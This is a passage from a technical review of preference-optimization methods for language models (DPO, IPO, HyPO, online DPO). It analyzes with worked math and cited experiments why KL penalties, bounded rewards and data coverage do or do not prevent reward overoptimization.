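3. The mean squared error is 0.01, as the assumption allows. The value of y3 does not enter it, because π_ref never produces y3.
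4. Probabilities must sum to one, so y3 receives the missing 0.095.
5. The reverse KL divergence now contains the term 0.095 · log(0.095 / 0), which is infinite. Since the reward is bounded, J is −∞.

(The published proof divides by Z where it should multiply, but the argument above still holds with this corrected.) The same error does more damage at a smaller β. At β = 0.1, step 2 multiplies the probabilities by exp(−1), and 63% of the total probability goes to y3.

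A language model gives every response some probability, so the literal infinity cannot occur. But the problem remains in a second construction by Song and colleagues, where every response has a positive probability. Suppose one response has a probability of 10^−8 under π_ref, and the implicit reward overvalues it by 100 but is exact everywhere else. The mean squared error is only 100² × 10^−8, or 0.0001, but at β = 1 the policy multiplies that response's weight by e^100, about 10^43, and generates almost nothing else. Song and colleagues use this case to show that the forward KL divergence, which averages over π_ref's responses instead of the trained model's, can also be arbitrarily large.

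For IPO, they make the stronger assumption that the policy exactly minimizes the loss averaged over everything π_ref could write, as if the data were unlimited. With π_ref again at (0.5, 0.5, 0), the policy can still give y3 any share of the probability, as in Azar and colleagues' counterexample. Any positive share makes the reverse KL divergence infinite.

These propositions show that accuracy on the data does not guarantee a good policy, but they do not show that training will find a bad one. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) makes this objection, noting that it is unclear whether DPO could output the implicit reward in the counterexample.

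Under global coverage, accuracy on the data is enough to guarantee that J(π_DPO) falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times C_glo √ε, as Song and colleagues show. Because π_DPO is the best policy for its own implicit reward, its shortfall is at most the average error in the reward difference between a response from the optimal policy and one from π_DPO. The data control that error only for pairs from π_ref. Switching to the other two policies introduces a factor of C_glo for each response, and both factors are inside a square root, so the bound is multiplied by C_glo overall. With C_glo = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is of order 10, which is of little use if rewards differ by only a few points, and with C_glo = 10^235 the bound is useless.

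The theorem also assumes this accuracy, which coverage alone does not guarantee. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and are equally likely under π_ref, so coverage is perfect. The policy has a single parameter θ, with probabilities proportional to (e^θ, e^−θ, 1), so it cannot raise the probabilities of both better responses at once. If nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best one. At β = 10, the policy moves to about (0.37, 0.30, 0.33) and its average reward falls from 1 to 0.97.

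### Why a bounded reward limits the divergence

Let r̂ be the reward model that RLHF fits to the rankings. If every value of r̂ lies between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy's reverse KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. To see why, write that policy as π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms and averaging over the policy's own responses gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[r̂] / β − log Z.

Z is the average of exp(r̂/β) over responses from π_ref. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so log Z is at least E_ref[r̂] / β, where E_ref averages over π_ref's responses. The divergence is therefore at most (E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂]) / β. Both averages lie between −R′ and R′, so the divergence is at most 2R′/β.

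With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20. The formula for π also implies that no response becomes more than exp(2R′/β), or about 500 million, times as likely as it was under the reference policy. A response with a reference probability of 10^−15 can therefore reach at most 5 × 10^−7. Here β does limit the divergence, and doubling it halves the bound. The same algebra applies to DPO with its implicit reward in place of r̂, but the DPO loss does not cap that reward.

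Because the RLHF policy stays within this distance, Song and colleagues can bound its shortfall assuming only local coverage. The shortfall is at most a constant times C_ε √ε_reward, where ε is 2R′/β and ε_reward is the reward model's mean squared error on responses from π_ref.

This result depends on the bound R′. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on their counterexample if the learned reward of y3 could grow without limit. They argue that unlimited growth is unrealistic for a neural network and that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning, whereas a policy's log ratios have no similar natural limit.

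This is a fair account of practice, but it means that the guarantee comes from the cap, not from the separate reward model itself. The paper's own analysis supports this reading, since DPO would have the same guarantee if we could discard every policy with a reverse KL divergence above 2R′/β before training. The cap must also be small relative to β to be useful. With R′ = 10 and β = 0.05, the bound is 400, but even a policy that always gave a response with a reference probability of 10^−15 would have a divergence of only about 35.

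### Two-stage solutions as a subset of DPO's

A few months earlier, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, had compared the policies that DPO can produce with those that PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, can produce. They prove that every policy PPO can reach from a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss cannot be reached by PPO in this way. The first result follows from the derivation of DPO, in which the optimal policy's implicit reward fits the rankings as well as the reward model does.

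The example for the other direction has one comparison, in which y1 beats y2, and a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5, 0) over y1, y2 and y3. If a and b are the trained probabilities of y1 and y2, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which is lowest whenever b is zero. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimizes it. PPO cannot produce this policy, because a reference probability of zero stays zero under any finite reward. The PPO solution is (1, 0, 0).

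Song and colleagues object that this example allows arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward and requires a preference so certain that the true reward is unbounded. Their own counterexample avoids both problems. But the strict inclusion also depends on π_ref giving some response zero probability. If every response has positive probability and the reward model can be any function, each DPO solution's implicit reward is a best-fitting reward model, and maximizing it under the KL penalty returns the same policy, so the two sets are equal. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves a version of this equivalence for reward models and policies that can express the same reward functions, assuming exact optimization. Any difference in practice must come from violating one of these conditions, for example by capping the reward or stopping the optimizer early.

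Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, where the preference data covered only some prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 under the reference policy to 0.23. The reward model also overvalued uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which the researchers attribute to its explicit KL penalty. The result does not depend on the reference policy giving a response zero probability. It also partly answers the objection about reachability, because ordinary DPO training did move probability to a response without evidence for it. However, this is a single small example, and the shift is modest.

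### Adding the missing samples

If overoptimization occurs because the KL penalty never applies to the model's own responses, adding a penalty that does should help, even without new preference labels. Song and colleagues tested this with a method called HyPO (hybrid preference optimization). Each step computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of ranked pairs, then samples unlabeled responses from the current model and uses their log ratios to estimate the reverse KL divergence. The update penalizes that divergence with a separate coefficient, λ.

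Two Pythia models were trained on the TL;DR summaries for one epoch, with β = 0.05 for both methods, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Method | Reverse KL | Win rate (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 44.90 | 42.17% |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 27.07 | 46.44% |
| 2.8B | DPO | 68.95 | 44.39% |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 48.98 | 50.50% |

The drop in divergence is large compared with the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is clearer for the 2.8B model than for the 1.4B model, where the standard deviation across seeds was about 2.5 points for each method. In a further five-epoch run, HyPO's divergence on held-out posts stayed below DPO's, but this comparison of divergence alone does not show whether HyPO also prevents the decline in quality.

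DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten, from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO left the score almost unchanged at 8.09, but its chat version also penalized length, which may explain part of the difference.

The summarization result supports the explanation, since the labels were the same and the main change was the penalty. But it doesn't show whether the penalty has to be computed on the model's own samples. A larger β or stopping training earlier would also have reduced the divergence, and Tang and colleagues had found that quality depended much more on the divergence than on the choice of loss. Comparing HyPO with DPO at the same divergence would settle this.

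*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) also uses offline pairs for the preference signal and unlabelled samples to limit the reverse KL divergence, but in a different algorithm. Its guarantee assumes local coverage separately, because a limit on the divergence does not imply it.

HyPO's win rates were still lower than PPO's. Song and colleagues suggest this may be because a learned reward function generalizes better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* treats the missing penalty as one of several causes of the gap between offline and online training. It notes that SimPO, an offline method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks, and that online methods also outperform offline ones on tasks where staying near the reference has little value.

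The paper's own experiment compared offline DPO with a version that sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original pairs, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The online version did better with the same loss and settings, which the paper takes as evidence that regularization is not the full explanation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the online version applied the DPO penalty to summaries the model had just written. The formula was the same, but the penalty applied to text much closer to what a KL penalty would cover.

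### New labels on the model's own responses

Online training can also collect new judgements on the model's current responses, which changes the coverage itself. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple version. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, annotators label them, and DPO fits a new policy to the new pairs, always with the original π_ref in the loss. The analysis assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features. It measures coverage by comparing how much those features vary under the sampling policy and under the target policy.

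The central result is a feedback loop in which a policy closer to the target covers it better, so the next batch of pairs is more informative and brings the policy closer still. If the current parameters are a distance r from the target parameters, the squared distance after a round of n new pairs is at most proportional to C(r)/n, where C(r) is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance r.

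For example, suppose C(r) = e^(2r), an upper bound that always holds in this setting, the distance starts at r = 3, and each batch is large enough that the new squared distance is 0.01 · C(r). The distance falls to 2.0, 0.74, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. A learner that drew all five batches from π_ref would keep the initial coverage of about 400 and, by the same formula, end at a distance of about 0.90.

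Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any offline learner needs about C/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the target, where C is the initial coverage. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of C log(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R is the initial distance. Poor initial coverage still limits on-policy DPO, because the first batch comes from π_ref and must contain at least about C pairs.

They then trained a Pythia model on TL;DR posts, with a larger reward model supplying the labels. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds. Offline DPO, trained for five epochs on the first round's data, leveled off early and got worse after the first epoch. The reference model had written all of that data, so the decline can occur without responses from another source. But the offline model saw the same pairs five times, while the on-policy model received new labels each round, so repetition may also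 be a cause. The offline model held up better on general chat, where after three epochs it had a length-controlled win rate of 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, above the on-policy model's 39.8% after one round but below its 45.4% after three.

Xu and colleagues found that better coverage improved DPO but did not fix all of its problems. They trained a version of Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. When the starting model had been tuned on unrelated instructions, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time. Tuning that model first on safe responses from the dataset raised the rate to 71.8%, and repeated rounds of training on its own labelled responses raised it to 99.9%, about the same as PPO. But its responses were still much less helpful than PPO's. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, DPO solved none of the test problems and the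 iterative version solved 3.2%, compared with 15.2% before preference training and 22.4% for PPO.

Sampling from the current model is also not enough if the penalty measures divergence from the wrong policy. Kim and colleagues studied REBEL, an on-policy method that fits log ratios to differences in a reward model's scores and, in each round, penalizes divergence from the previous round's policy. After K rounds with the same β, the exact solution is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(K r(y)/β), which is equivalent to dividing β by K. On AlpacaEval 2, REBEL's length-controlled win rate rose to 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A variant that subtracts part of the reward already learned, to keep the rounds from compounding, was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

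## Near-deterministic preferences and the IPO argument

The KL penalty in DPO can lose its effect even on responses that annotators compared. If every label on a pair favors the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the other response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues made this argument in October 2023, before the systematic experiments on overoptimization in offline training, and designed IPO to avoid the problem.

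### One goal for RLHF and DPO

The argument starts from a general goal called Ψ-preference optimization, or ΨPO. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that people prefer y to y′, and let μ again be the distribution that produces the compared responses. For some non-decreasing function Ψ, the goal is to

maximize E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the trained policy π and y′ comes from μ. The first term rewards a policy whose responses tend to beat responses from μ, and Ψ sets how much each level of preference is worth. The rest is the same as in RLHF, so the solution has the same form. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/β), where g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over responses y′ from μ.

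RLHF and DPO correspond to the log odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of preferring y to y′ are exactly r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, and a constant doesn't change which policy is best. ΨPO with this choice therefore has the same optimum as RLHF, and so the same optimum as DPO. (RLHF and DPO agree with each other more widely than this. Azar and colleagues prove that they share an optimum even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, as long as some finite reward function fits the preferences best.)

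The log odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.33% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 60%, because both changes multiply the odds by 1.5. This weighting comes from the Bradley-Terry model, and few people would choose it deliberately.

### What certainty does to the penalty

Suppose there are only two responses, and people prefer y to y′ with probability p. The solution then gives

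π(y′) / π(y) = (π_ref(y′) / π_ref(y)) · ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β).

As p approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero for any finite β, because a preference with probability 1 requires an infinite difference in reward, while the KL penalty is bounded. For example, if the two responses are equally likely under π_ref, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, so the penalty cannot exceed about 0.69β.

This holds only when the preference is completely certain. At β = 10, the odds in favor of the winning response must be about 10^20 to 1 before the loser's share falls to 1%, so a large β still restrains the policy when preferences are strong but not certain. At β = 0.1, a preference of 80% already cuts the loser's share to about one in a million, which is the correct solution to the RLHF objective at such a small β. The failure that Azar and colleagues describe is that β stops having any effect.

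Few true preferences are completely certain, but the labels DPO learns from can easily make them look certain. If people prefer y to y′ 80% of the time, three independent labels all favor y with probability 0.8³, or 0.51, and five do so with probability 0.33. With only one label, the observed preference is always 0 or 1. Fisch and colleagues point out that most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair, so the observed preference on a typical pair is exactly 0 or 1. If the labels all favor y, the DPO optimum gives y′ zero probability, even though 20% of people prefer it.

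Azar and colleagues attribute overoptimization to the combination of the unbounded function Ψ and the lack of a separate reward model. In practice, a separate reward model underfits near-deterministic preference labels, which keeps its rewards finite.

### How IPO fixes the target

IPO keeps the ΨPO objective but sets Ψ to the identity, Ψ(q) = q. Each response is then valued at p(y ≻ μ), its average probability of beating a response drawn from μ, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two responses, the preferred one beats the other with probability p, and both the reference policy and μ are uniform. The two values then differ by p − 1/2, and the optimal IPO policy chooses the preferred response with probability σ((p − 1/2)/β). Under DPO, that probability is σ(log(p/(1 − p))/β).

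| Preference for the winner | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.574 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.620 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.91 |

In the bottom row, DPO puts all probability on the preferred response at both values of β, while IPO's solution still depends on β. The last column, which uses the β at which IPO matches DPO on a preference of 0.8, shows that much of the gap between the β = 1 columns is a difference in scale. The same β constrains the policy much more tightly in IPO than in DPO, so at equal β IPO diverges less even when preferences are far from certain.

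To train on this goal without a reward model, Azar and colleagues follow the same route as DPO. Let ρ(y, y′) again be the difference between the log ratios log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)). At the optimum,

ρ(y, y′) = (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)) / β.

A squared-error loss can push ρ towards the right-hand side, but nobody knows p(y ≻ μ). IPO therefore replaces the right-hand side with I/β, where I is 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise. This target is wrong for any single pair, but when averaged over all pairs, the new loss differs from the old one only by a constant. The proof relies on ρ being a function of y minus the same function of y′, and on y and y′ being independent draws from μ.

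Each comparison then counts twice, once in the order (y_w, y_l) with I = 1 and once in reverse with I = 0. Writing ρ for ρ(y_w, y_l), the average of the two squared errors is

½ [(ρ − 1/β)² + ρ²] = (ρ − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²).

The last term is constant, so training moves ρ towards 1/(2β). If four of a pair's five labels favor y, the targets average to 0.6 · 1/(2β), which gives the 0.574 in the table.

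With one label per pair, IPO gives every pair the same target margin in implicit reward, 1/2, however strong the preference is. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for this because the fixed target exaggerates weak preferences and understates strong ones. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that IPO is equivalent to fitting a soft label of σ(1/2), as if 62.2% of people preferred each winner.

When there are only two possible responses, this caution can make the policy worse on average than ignoring the penalty would. In the pair with a true preference of 80% and a single label, the label favors the better response 80% of the time. In the limit, DPO ignores the penalty and always gives the labelled winner, so on average it gives the better response 80% of the time. IPO at β = 1 gives the labelled winner 62% of the time, so it gives the better response only 57% of the time, up from 50% before training.

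Overfitting to single labels therefore explains why β fails to keep the model close to the reference model, but it can't explain a decline in quality on its own. The harm has to come from responses outside the pair. The loss doesn't fully determine where probability goes, so some may go to responses that nobody judged. Shared parameters can also spread an exaggerated margin to other text. Labels decided by chance can do harm too when a prompt has many responses that annotators rarely compare.

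### Experiments with three and four actions

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on problems with no prompt and only a few possible actions. They gave each action one adjustable score, trained the scores for 18,000 steps with Adam, a standard optimizer, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

One experiment uses three comparisons, one for each pair of responses, that fit the ranking y_a > y_b > y_c. DPO put all the probability on y_a at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. With a uniform reference, minimizing the IPO loss exactly on these data gives y_a, y_b and y_c probabilities of (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) at β = 1 and (0.96, 0.03, 0.001) at β = 0.1. IPO can therefore produce a nearly deterministic policy too, but only if the developer chooses a small β.

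In another experiment, the printed dataset cannot produce the reported change in the probability of y_c, because neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss depends on that action's score. The surrounding text describes actions that never win and an unobserved pair (y_a, y_c), which would fit a dataset in which y_a beats y_b and y_b beats y_c. With those data, DPO gives y_c zero probability at every β, while the exact IPO solution gives it 19% at β = 1 and 9% at β = 0.5. If this was the intended dataset, y_c lost its only comparison, so the experiment would again illustrate the effect of deterministic preferences and would not show that IPO restrains responses missing from the data.

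The last experiment uses four actions with known preference probabilities. Each row below gives the chance that its action beats the action in each column.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| y4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first three actions form a cycle, which no reward function can represent, and y4 beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that IPO kept the policy closer to uniform as β rose, and that at β = 0.1 IPO chose y4 while DPO chose y1. DPO favored y1 because it beats y2 99% of the time.

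The printed numbers don't support that difference if all actions are sampled equally often. At DPO's optimum, each action's average win probability under the implicit reward must equal its true average, p(y ≻ μ). The average under the implicit reward rises with the action's own reward, so DPO ranks actions by p(y ≻ μ), as IPO does. The true averages are 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, so both methods should put y4 first. At β = 0.1, DPO gives y4 more than 99.9% of the probability and IPO gives it 78%. With equal sampling and a uniform reference, the methods differ in how far they move from the reference but always rank the actions in the same order. The reported choice of y1 may come from a misprint in the matrix or from a feature of the training that the paper doesn't describe.

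### Noisy labels and finite training

One objection to applying this argument to real training is that annotators disagree, so preferences in a large dataset are not unanimous. Another is that training stops long before any probability reaches zero, and Azar and colleagues themselves mention early stopping as a partial remedy.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, analyzed both conditions for a single pair under continuous gradient training. With one consistent label, DPO's ρ satisfies

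u + log u = β²t + constant, where u = exp(βρ) and t is training time.

For large t, ρ grows roughly like (1/β) log(β²t), so it never stops but slows down drastically. IPO's ρ instead approaches 1/(2β) exponentially fast.

By this formula, β still matters at any finite time. Starting from ρ = 0, a run with β = 0.1 reaches ρ = 10 after about 270 units of time, while a run with β = 1 reaches 5.6 in the same time. After 22,000 units, the two runs are at about 54 and 10, respectively. The claim that DPO ignores β is therefore true in the limit but misleading for any actual run. In the Pythia experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that the final KL divergence clearly depended on β for all three losses, including DPO.

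The timing of the quality peak also counts against the determinism argument. In most of the 6.9B Pythia runs with a small β, quality peaked before training had used any pair twice. If driving a response's probability to zero takes many steps on the same pair, that process cannot have gone far by then. Shared parameters could speed it up if many pairs push the model in the same direction, but then the effect would come from what the pairs have in common, and the number of labels on each pair would matter less.

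Suppose a fraction ε of the labels on a pair are flipped. Xu and colleagues show that DPO's ρ then settles at (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε), which is finite for any ε above zero. IPO's target shrinks to (1 − 2ε)/(2β). At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, DPO settles at 13.9 and IPO at 3.

They also tested this by deliberately flipping labels while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Without flips, the log ratio between the preferred and dispreferred answers reached 1041 under DPO. With 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped, it ended at 114, 97 and 64. The formula alone predicts 29, 22 and 14. With one correction factor, fitted to the run without flips, it predicts 130, 97 and 61, close to the measured values.

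The experiment is evidence against one reply to the noise objection, that a large network will memorize each label, right or wrong, so every pair stays unanimous. If the model had memorized the flipped pairs separately, flipping 5% of the labels should have lowered the average by about a tenth. It fell by nearly nine tenths, which suggests that training pooled evidence across pairs through shared parameters. However, the team trained only small added matrices (a method called LoRA), and full training might leave more room for memorization.

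Disagreement among annotators probably prevents the literal divergence in Azar and colleagues' argument, but it doesn't keep the model close to the reference policy. A log ratio of 64 still means that the model gives one answer about 10^28 times the probability of the other.

In a longer run of 2,000 steps on clean labels, DPO's log ratio reached 1540, while IPO's fluctuated around its target of 5. The same contrast appeared on three more datasets and in six more models from five families. IPO did not always reach its target, ending at about 0, 8.5 and 1.1 on the three datasets, but it stayed far below DPO's values of 160 or more. The single-pair formula does not explain why DPO's values grew so large. At β = 0.1, a log ratio of 1540 is a margin of 154 if the reference policy had no strong preference, and the pair's own gradient is nearly zero long before that point. Updates from other pairs,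 or the optimizer, must have produced most of the growth.

### IPO's target depends on how responses were sampled

IPO scores a response by how often it beats responses drawn from a comparison distribution μ, so changing μ changes IPO's objective. DPO doesn't depend on μ if the Bradley-Terry model holds and the data are unlimited, because it then recovers differences in reward under any sampling distribution that covers all the responses.

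For example, suppose people prefer y1 to y2 80% of the time, and a poor response y3 loses to y1 99.0% of the time and to y2 96.2% of the time. These numbers fit the Bradley-Terry model. At β = 1, if half the sampled responses are y1 and half are y2, IPO's target for the difference in their log ratios is 0.3. If 80% of the sampled responses are y3 and the rest are split evenly between y1 and y2, the target drops to 0.083, because y1 and y2 both beat y3 almost every time and their average win rates move closer together. DPO's optimum keeps the difference at log 4, or 1.39, in both cases.

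In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found that, under fairly broad conditions, shifting the sampling towards better responses widens the gaps between responses in IPO's solution, which makes the policy more concentrated. A dataset of responses from a strong model can therefore produce a more extreme policy than a dataset from a weak model, at the same β and with the same underlying preferences.

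The sampling distribution can also change the order in which IPO ranks responses. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO will rank a response first whenever it beats every other response head to head. In the four-action matrix, y4 is such a response. But if y2 makes up more than about 58% of the sampled responses and the others are equally common, y1 overtakes y4, because y1 beats y2 99% of the time and that win rate now carries most of the weight in y1's average. DPO ranks responses by the same averages, so its order changes in the same way. For some preferences with a consistent order from best to worst, the choice of sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last.

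Such reversals require preferences that depart from the Bradley-Terry pattern. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO preserves the order under any sampling if preferences get stronger the further apart two responses are in the ranking, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model. They built preference matrices from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, by comparing each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness. This method makes inconsistencies more likely, yet 4,924 matrices had the regular pattern and only 118 had cycles. On this evidence, sampling changes the size of IPO's targets much more often than their order.

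The bounded target also offers little protection when developers repeat the training. Chen and colleagues analyzed training in which each round uses the latest policy both to generate new responses and as the new reference policy. If preferences follow the regular pattern, the rounds compound as they do in REBEL, and the policy converges to giving only the top-ranked response.

### IPO and DPO on language models

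In the Pythia summarization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found that IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO and SLiC and generally reached a lower KL divergence at the same β. They read this as support for Azar and colleagues' argument. But quality still declined under IPO in all but the largest model.

SLiC is a sharper test than IPO of whether unbounded margins are the main cause of the decline. Its loss is flat once the margin reaches 1, so even a unanimous label produces no gradient beyond that point. If unbounded margins were the main cause, SLiC should have behaved like IPO, but it performed much like DPO. A finite target evidently isn't enough, at least when β is small and the target is correspondingly far away. IPO may do better because it also pulls back margins that overshoot, including those that updates on other pairs have pushed too far.

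Later comparisons have mostly found no advantage for IPO in final quality. The most careful of them, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025), tuned DPO, IPO and several other losses the same way, with at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. It used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters for summarization and general chat, and repeated the chat tests with Mistral 7B. After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. The study compares each method at its best setting, so it provides little evidence about how fast quality falls beyond that point. This result is expected if IPO's advantage is mainly that it moves the model less from its starting point at a given β, because choosing β separately for each method should remove most of that advantage.

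Hyperparameters used in practice suggest the same. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used IPO as a baseline on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They set β to 0.1 and the learning rate to 10^−6 for most methods, but to get good results from IPO, they had to divide log-probabilities by response length, raise β to 0.8 and cut the learning rate to 10^−7.

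The division by length makes the constraint weaker despite the higher β. The target becomes a difference of 1/(2 · 0.8) = 0.625 per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, that totals 125, compared with 5 for the original loss at β = 0.1. The version of IPO that worked well therefore allowed much larger changes than the original, although training at such a low learning rate may stop well short of the target.

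The table gives average scores over five seeds on IFEval, a benchmark that checks by program whether a model follows instructions. Xu and colleagues ran IPO at β = 0.1 without length normalization or tuning, and it had little effect. Label smoothing assumes that every label has a small probability of being wrong, which gives a loss a finite target, as real noise does. SimPO is the method with no reference policy.

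| Method | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 63.1 | 59.8 | 70.3 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 64.1 | 59.8 | 70.6 |
| SimPO | 66.5 | 60.9 | 73.9 |
| SimPO with label smoothing | 66.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

IPO scored 0.9 to 1.6 points below DPO. For two of the models, that gap is not much larger than the variation between seeds. On two models, IPO was no better than supervised fine-tuning. Its preference accuracy was also 2 to 10 points lower than DPO's in all six settings tested. So untuned IPO seems to avoid large margins by learning less from the preferences.

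The rows with label smoothing isolate the effect of a finite target because the rest of the loss stays the same. Smoothing lowered DPO's score on all three models, by 1.0 points on average, and raised SimPO's by 1.1. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reference policy already restrains DPO's margins, so a further limit only removes useful signal. That explanation seems to conflict with their own measurements, in which DPO's margins grew into the hundreds despite the reference policy.

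They also varied the smoothing in SimPO from 1% to 20%. The final margins fell from 1605 to 341, but downstream accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%. If large margins were harmful in themselves, cutting them by almost four fifths should have improved the results. But accuracy is a poor measure of the quality of a model's text, so repeating the experiment with win rates would be a stronger test.

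## Why a small KL divergence does not rule out large errors

The DPO loss does not limit the reverse KL divergence on the model's own responses. Huang and colleagues argue that even if training did limit it, the model could still overoptimize, because KL divergence is a poor measure of how uncertain the learned reward is. A policy can have a very small KL divergence from the reference and still give noticeable probability to responses that the data almost never cover.

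Take a response with a probability of one in a million under π_ref. The trained policy raises it to 1% and scales every other response down slightly. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

That divergence is tiny next to the divergences of 27 to 69 in the HyPO experiments. But the coverage coefficient, the average of π(y) / π_ref(y) over the policy's own responses, is 0.01 · 10,000 + 0.99 · 0.99, or about 101. The model now gives this response once in every hundred answers, but if π_ref wrote 100,000 pairs of responses, there is an 82% chance that none of them would include it.

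If the response were a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, raising its probability to 1% would produce a KL divergence of 0.22 nats and a coverage coefficient of 100 million. A KL limit does restrict such responses, but how rare they are makes little difference. A limit of 0.22 nats allows a probability of 2.4% for the one-in-a-million response and 1% for the one-in-a-trillion response.

### How reward errors carry over to a new policy

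The coverage coefficient matters because it controls how far errors in the learned reward can grow when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the error in the learned reward of y, relative to the average error on the reference policy's responses (rankings reveal only differences). The average size of the error over a new policy's responses is the sum of π(y) |e(y)|. Writing each term as π(y)/√π_ref(y) times √π_ref(y) |e(y)| and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

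average error under π ≤ √C(π) · ε,

where C(π) is the coverage coefficient and ε is the root-mean-square error over responses from π_ref. Training on more comparisons reduces ε, and C(π) sets how much of that accuracy the new policy loses.

Suppose the learned reward is wrong by 10 on the one-in-a-million response and exact elsewhere. Then ε is only 0.01. The new policy gives that response probability 0.01, so its actual average error is 0.01 · 10 = 0.1. The bound is √101 · 0.01, or 0.1005, which is almost exact. No similar inequality holds with KL divergence in place of C(π), because C(π) can be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is small.

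Penalizing the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, unlike penalizing KL, is equivalent to penalizing the coverage coefficient C(π). This divergence is half the average of (π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1)² over responses sampled from π_ref, which equals (C(π) − 1)/2.

### Single-policy and all-policy concentrability

An algorithm has a single-policy guarantee if, for any policy π* we want to match, the number of comparisons it needs grows with C(π*). With enough data, a model trained with such an algorithm is about as good as any policy that the data cover well. These policies include π_ref, whose coefficient is 1, so training cannot leave the model much worse than it started.

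With an all-policy guarantee, the number of comparisons needed grows with the largest C(π) among all the policies the model could become. One badly covered policy is enough to make this guarantee weak, even if π* is well covered, because training might produce that policy. In the three-response example used to introduce the coefficient, the data needed to match the policy that always gives the first response is proportional to a coefficient of 1.1 under a single-policy guarantee and 100 under an all-policy guarantee.

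Single-policy guarantees usually come from pessimism, which means valuing each response at the low end of the range consistent with the data. If one response has an estimated reward of 1.0 ± 0.1 and another has 1.5 ± 2, a pessimistic learner values them at 0.9 and −0.5 and picks the first. A learner that takes the highest estimate tends to pick responses whose rewards it has overestimated. When no estimate is too high, the learner loses reward only by undervaluing π*, and that loss is small if the data cover π* well.

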